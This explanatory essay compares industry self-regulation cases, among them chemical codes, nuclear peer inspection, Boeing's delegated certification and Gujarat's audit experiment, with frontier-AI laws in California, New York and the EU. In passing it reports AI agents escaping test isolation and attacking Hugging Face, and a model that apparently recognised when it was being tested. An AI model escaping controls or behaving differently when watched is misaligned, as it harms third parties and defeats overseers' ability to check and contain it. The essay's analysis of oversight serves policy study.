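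Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do, but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

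In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

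Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). This difference is small and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so this stricter test had little variation in membership to use.

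A comparison of the years before and after 1990 gives a clearer result. Non-members' yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about 2. This gap remained significant under the stricter test. But members may already have made the easiest cuts or reported their early emissions more fully than non-members.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". A dirty company could join, look the same as a clean one, and face less pressure to improve. Alternatively, the companies most in need of help may have joined to get it, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect.

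Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, membership is a more plausible cause. The method fails if the company also uses what it learns in New Jersey to reduce pollution at the Louisiana plant.

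They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline. The figure depends on the sample and method. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and mostly found no effect on pollution relative to plant size, though some versions of the analysis found that air pollution rose by 7% to 9%. Neither study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

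Accidents seem to be different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found that the programme did improve members' safety. One likely reason is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Voluntary codes may therefore work better where companies already have a selfish reason to follow them.

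The industry later changed the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, published in the Duke Chronicle in 2002, quotes industry representatives as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. By 2005 every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping to make the programme more effective. The pollution figures above all predate mandatory certification, so they are evidence against codes that nobody outside the company checks, but they can't show how much certification helped.

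### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the institute as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010.

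A team of around 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked for other nuclear companies and joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their findings. They read records and watched staff handle simulated emergencies. The institute matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

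Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, the institute's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others there. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, the institute publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

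Grades also affected the companies' costs. Nuclear companies insured their plants through an insurer they owned together, which looked at the grades and charged well-run plants less. No company had tried to leave the institute. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, carried out its own inspections, and the institute told it about serious problems. This mattered at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where the institute's inspectors reported from 1984 that workers were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the regulator eventually ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by the institute condemned the company's plan to reopen, and several top executives lost their jobs.

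In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees calls this self-regulation a surprising success. Because a meltdown at one company could ruin all the others, each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. But Rees also credits the regulator, which he has called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Plants improved. Jim Ellis, the institute's head, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that the typical reactor's output had risen from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91%, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about seven per reactor each year to none at the average reactor, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

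This evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence on chemicals, because every American nuclear company belonged to the institute and there are no non-members to compare them with. Companies might also have achieved some of these gains without the institute, since the regulator became stricter after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and running a reactor without interruptions makes money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that the institute depends on the industry for its funding.

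### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how a strong regulator can fail if it relies on the companies it regulates for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft, but it lacks the staff to check every part. Under a programme required by Congress, it delegates some of the work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check Boeing's designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

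There are good reasons for this arrangement. The engineers who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that built it, and American airlines had a very good safety record under delegation. But the representatives answer to both the company and the regulator, whose interests conflict if a safety problem would delay the aircraft or raise its price.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a failed sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. CBS News, reporting on a congressional investigation, says Boeing preferred not to draw attention to MCAS because the FAA might have required pilots to train in simulators if it had treated the software as a new function. That could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract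 with Southwest Airlines alone. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff agreed not to discuss MCAS outside the company.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure ended its investigation in September 2020 with its *Final Committee Report*, which has a chapter on production pressure. The committee was concerned that Boeing had put undue pressure on its authorised representatives. It also found "inherent conflicts of interest" between Boeing and the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. In some instances in 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

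The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and two crashes cannot show how often delegation fails. But they show that an aircraft can comply with the rules and still be unsafe. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. An AI developer could likewise pass every required test but miss a danger the tests do not cover.

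A company employee who acts for a regulator needs a way to report problems without going through the company, and protection from managers who dislike the result. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed are in a better position because they work for outside organisations.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

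A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000. An auditor who took every sample would have lost about 16,000 rupees and perhaps the customer too, so it was cheaper to invent the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants and made four changes for them:

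- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

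To find out how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of their particulate readings were just below the limit, as if they had picked a number that would not attract attention.

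Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, but the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to cut pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimate.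 When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Auditors' readings jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But the bonuses might have achieved little if factories could still have hired a different auditor. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

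### What separates success from failure

Four conditions help explain these results. Outsiders can measure companies' performance, companies share a reputation, they do not choose who checks them, and someone outside the industry can impose a serious penalty.

| Case | Measurable performance | Shared reputation | Independent checkers | Outside penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
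| Responsible Care before 2002 | Yes, but the codes set no targets | Yes | No | None for breaking the codes | No sign of lower pollution from membership |
| American nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, very strong | Mostly, from other companies | Yes | Large improvement, with other possible causes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly | Limited | No, for delegated work | Yes, but the FAA lacked key information | Two crashes |
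| Gujarat, old system | Yes | Little | No | Yes, but auditors hid violations | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | About 5% falsely within the limit; less pollution |

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a scheme, but the chemical industry shows that this reputation may not make them follow the scheme's rules. If outsiders cannot tell members apart, a careless company benefits from the others' good name. Gujarat's factories had little shared reputation to protect, but they cut their pollution when the regulator began to receive honest audit reports.

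Penalties are not enough either. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, yet auditors still lied for their customers. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but Boeing had not told the agency everything it needed to know. Penalties and honest information each make the other more useful, as in the two-company game described earlier.

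The five cases in the table cannot prove a general law, especially since the industries differ in many other ways. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate in which some researchers find that voluntary pollution programmes work quite well. But only the Gujarat study was a randomised experiment, and it most directly supports using independent checkers.

### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

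Outsiders can measure some of what AI models do, such as how often they help with a dangerous request. The chance of a rare disaster is much harder to measure. Nuclear companies had a similar problem with meltdowns, but they could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. AI developers could count how often their agents exceeded their permissions or got past a safeguard. For these counts to be useful to the public, developers would need a common definition of these events and a duty to report them.

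A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Factories in Gujarat knew when an auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. This is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. Testing an AI model without warning its developer may not be enough, because the model itself may recognise the test, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to. Evaluators would also need records of how the model behaves in real use.

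AI developers share a reputation to some extent. A disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all, and the chief executives who back slower development seem to recognise this. But they also compete for the same customers. Government regulation meant that nuclear companies faced much less competition, so they could lend each other inspectors without giving away much of commercial value. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI for two weeks might learn how to build a better product. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty with drilling companies, and warned that they might also worry about antitrust claims.

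Independent checking is the weakest of the four conditions for AI, although it may be the easiest to improve. Developers still mostly choose their evaluators and control what those evaluators see, as OpenAI reportedly did after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's trust must approve the company's outside reviewers. This helps, but the trust is itself part of the company's structure.

A system like Gujarat's could start with a levy on developers. A public body would use the money to pay approved evaluators a fixed fee, assign them to companies, and have a second team repeat one test in five. Because companies would not choose their evaluators, an evaluator who reported bad results would not lose the next contract. But few organisations can test a frontier model properly, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Those firms all used standard methods to measure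 the same pollutants, while two good teams testing a model might disagree about what a result means. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be hard until they agreed on how to measure it.

Outside penalties exist but are patchy. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and the EU has binding rules for the most capable models. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump has no legal force, and companies had a mixed record of keeping the earlier White House commitments. Insurers could add pressure, as they do on nuclear plants, but a frontier developer can release a model without insurance. As a warning, the oil spill commission cites a voluntary programme from 2004 under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman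 called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. A nuclear plant stays in one place, uses a familiar design, and changes slowly enough for an inspection every two years. A frontier developer would release six or seven major models between inspections. Chemical pollution also builds up where people can measure it and respond, whereas a stolen model can spread around the world before anyone finishes investigating. The chemical programme and the nuclear institute each began after a disaster had frightened companies into cooperating, and AI governance that began the same way would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

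The nuclear case also counts against treating responsibility as a substitute for halting work. In its first 15 years, the institute persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems. The companies lost income while those plants were idle, but they had little reason to fear that a rival would build a better reactor and take their customers. AI developers do have that fear, so an inspector who could stop only one company would face much stronger resistance than one who could also hold that company's rivals to the same standard.

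## Laws that require companies to govern themselves

An inspector can hold rival developers to the same standard only if a law covers all of them. California, New York and the European Union now have such laws for frontier AI. These laws mostly require each developer to write its own safety plan, follow it and report serious failures, and they set few rules for how safe a model must be.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. Management-based regulation requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Under technology-based regulation, the regulator tells companies which equipment or procedures to use. Under performance-based regulation, it sets a result, such as a limit on pollution, and companies decide how to achieve it.

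American food safety rules work this way. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, but bacteria are hard to detect that way. Under rules from 1996, each meat or poultry plant must identify the points in production where it can control a hazard, set a limit at each one and record its checks. A plant that makes cooked burgers might choose its ovens, set a minimum temperature and destroy any batch that doesn't reach it. The government does not approve the plan in advance, but inspectors can read it, review the records and take their own samples.

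Coglianese and Lazer think this approach works best when companies differ greatly and the regulator cannot easily measure results. A company usually knows more about its risks than the regulator does, and its staff may be more willing to follow rules the company wrote itself.

### Why it might suit AI, and how it can fail

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that both conditions apply to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which only work if somebody knows where the road goes. For example, if a regulator banned developers from using race as an input, a hiring model could still discriminate by learning from postcodes, and the ban might stop its developer from checking whether it did.

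Coglianese and Crum favour putting AI on a leash, which lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. Companies would have to look for possible harms, test for them, and keep monitoring after release. Coglianese and Crum still support fixed rules for narrow tasks, such as a standard test for a car's brakes.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the reviewer would have had to foresee the need for it.

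The main weakness of management-based regulation is that a company may write a plan and not follow it. If a regulator can't measure the results, it will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Food inspectors can test a burger for bacteria, but regulators have no similar test for rare disasters. In the earlier email assistant example, the developer could truthfully write that it tested its filter against 1,000 attacks, but a regulator who read only the plan would not learn that the filter's own engineers wrote them all.

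### What happened when states required pollution plans

The best-known test of such laws comes from the 1990s, when 14 American states made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The factories had to review their processes and set goals, but generally did not have to meet those goals.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed about 31,000 plants and compared changes in states that adopted these planning laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws had toxic releases that weighed about 30% less than would otherwise have been expected. The difference faded, and after about six years Bennear could no longer detect it.

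A likely explanation is that companies found the cheap improvements, such as repairing leaks or buying less solvent, when they wrote their first plan and had fewer left to find in later years. Managers may also have started copying the previous year's plan.

This is a much better result than researchers found for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, although neither the state laws nor the code required a particular cut in pollution. One important difference is that the laws applied to clean and dirty companies alike, so a dirty company could not improve its image by joining.

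The factories reported their own releases, which weakens the evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the 30% could therefore be a change in reporting rather than in pollution. States that passed these laws may also have put other pressure on polluters.

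Even a temporary effect could be valuable for AI, since six years is longer than ChatGPT has existed. But an AI developer may discover a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce, whereas a factory manager can see from a new plan which leak to repair.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of the model's weights, but each company decides how to address them.

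Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Such use can cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

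The definition of a critical incident is narrow, however. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that it did not have to report a serious escape.

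New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers similar companies. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. The state's public records law will not apply to the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank and may keep dangerous details from criminals, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the state responds.

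The largest developers must register with a new office in New York State, which opened its online portal on 10 November. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had no full-time employee until September. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

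*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but they may also wait too long. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets officials check what the companies say. But Singer and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents.

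### Which jobs the EU wants filled

The EU AI Act regulates a company's internal organisation more closely. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious risks that could spread across the EU. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

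A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for systemic risk at several levels:

- A board committee, for example, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Senior executives own the risks from the work they run.
- Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangements work.

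This closely resembles the three lines model, which frontier developers had been slow to adopt voluntarily. Under the code, the company should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses a common complaint among responsible-AI staff, who often lacked the resources to do their jobs.

Signing the code is optional, but a developer that refuses must show the European Commission's AI Office that it complies with the act in some other way. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the act.

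Other parts of the act cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or medicine. The act requires their makers to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for as long as the system is in use. They must also have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incidents that states what managers and other staff are accountable for.

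Deployers have duties as well. If the hospital's dosing assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital would have to follow the maker's instructions, appoint people with the training and authority to oversee the assistant, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the assistant was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities. An overseer who checked the logs might notice that the child's dose was more than twice the correct amount, though perhaps not before the child received it.

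Most of these high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

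| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; the AI Office could fine developers from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

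The AI Office can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no official can do under either American law. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to allowing a pause, although it lets the office stop sales in Europe but not training elsewhere.

### One broken promise, before and after

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion promises in its framework that outsiders will test every new model before release. The developer then skips the test to meet a launch date, and nobody gets hurt.

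| | Under older California law | Under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can take the company to court | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, or a customer who lost money | Only the attorney general |
| What they must prove | The promise was likely to mislead people | The company did not follow its framework |
| Maximum fine per violation | $2,500 | $1 million |
| Time the company takes to earn that much | Under 2 seconds | About 10 minutes |

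SB 53 makes the case much easier to prove. Under the older law, the company could argue that it had meant to keep the promise, or that hardly any customers had read it. Now the attorney general needs only the framework and evidence that the test did not happen. An employee who knows this could supply the evidence and would have some protection as a whistleblower.

The fine is still tiny compared with the company's revenue. If launching a week early raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $9.6 million. A repeat offence in New York would cost it about half an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue, which could make skipping the test not worth the risk. A lawsuit can also hurt a company because it has to hand over internal documents and its customers hear about the case.

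Making a promise enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that says it "may consider" outside testing can hardly violate that commitment. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to contain the promise to pause, as voluntary. The attorney general could still argue that a broken promise in the voluntary policy misled the public, but would probably have to use the older law and prove more.

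### Enforcement by late 2026

The largest case so far relies on the older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still form part of the case.

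California says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was experimenting with, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and says it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

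OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. This illustrates why a plan and a duty to report are not enough without someone who can demand records. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the state says OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The suit accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

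The state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading message to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court counted that way and upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

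The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance. If the judge barred OpenAI from testing dangerous models until its safeguards worked, that would be a pause for one company under laws that are not specific to AI.

California does not seem to have announced any fines under SB 53, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months and does not appear to have used it. The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

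Federal politicians have tried to override the states. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and neither attempt stopped California from suing or New York from opening its register.

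Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, just as companies began to adopt the president's voluntary accord.

### Too weak for large companies, too costly for small ones

Critics who think these laws are too weak can point to provisions that legislators removed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final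 version is much closer to California's law.

That ban would have set a minimum level of safety, though a vague one. The final law mainly requires a company to follow its own published plan, so a developer with a reckless plan can comply by carrying it out. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to write a precise safety standard for frontier models, and that publishing a plan at least lets everyone see how reckless it is.

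The opposite objection is that paperwork costs a small company proportionally more. If compliance takes four people and costs $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 5% for one earning $20 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company operating in all three states and in Europe may have to report the same incident to several authorities by different deadlines.

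This objection is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford four more staff. It is more convincing against the EU's high-risk rules, which can apply to a start-up with ten developers. The EU AI Act lets the smallest companies use a simpler quality management system, but they still have to assess risks, test their systems and keep records.

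The thresholds that protect small companies also leave gaps. A well-funded laboratory that trained a dangerous model but had no revenue would not need to publish a framework. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power each year, so a model just under the computing threshold in 2027 may be more dangerous than one just over it in 2025. Legislators could keep lowering that threshold, but that would cover more small companies. They could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in certain tests, if somebody other than the developer ran the tests.
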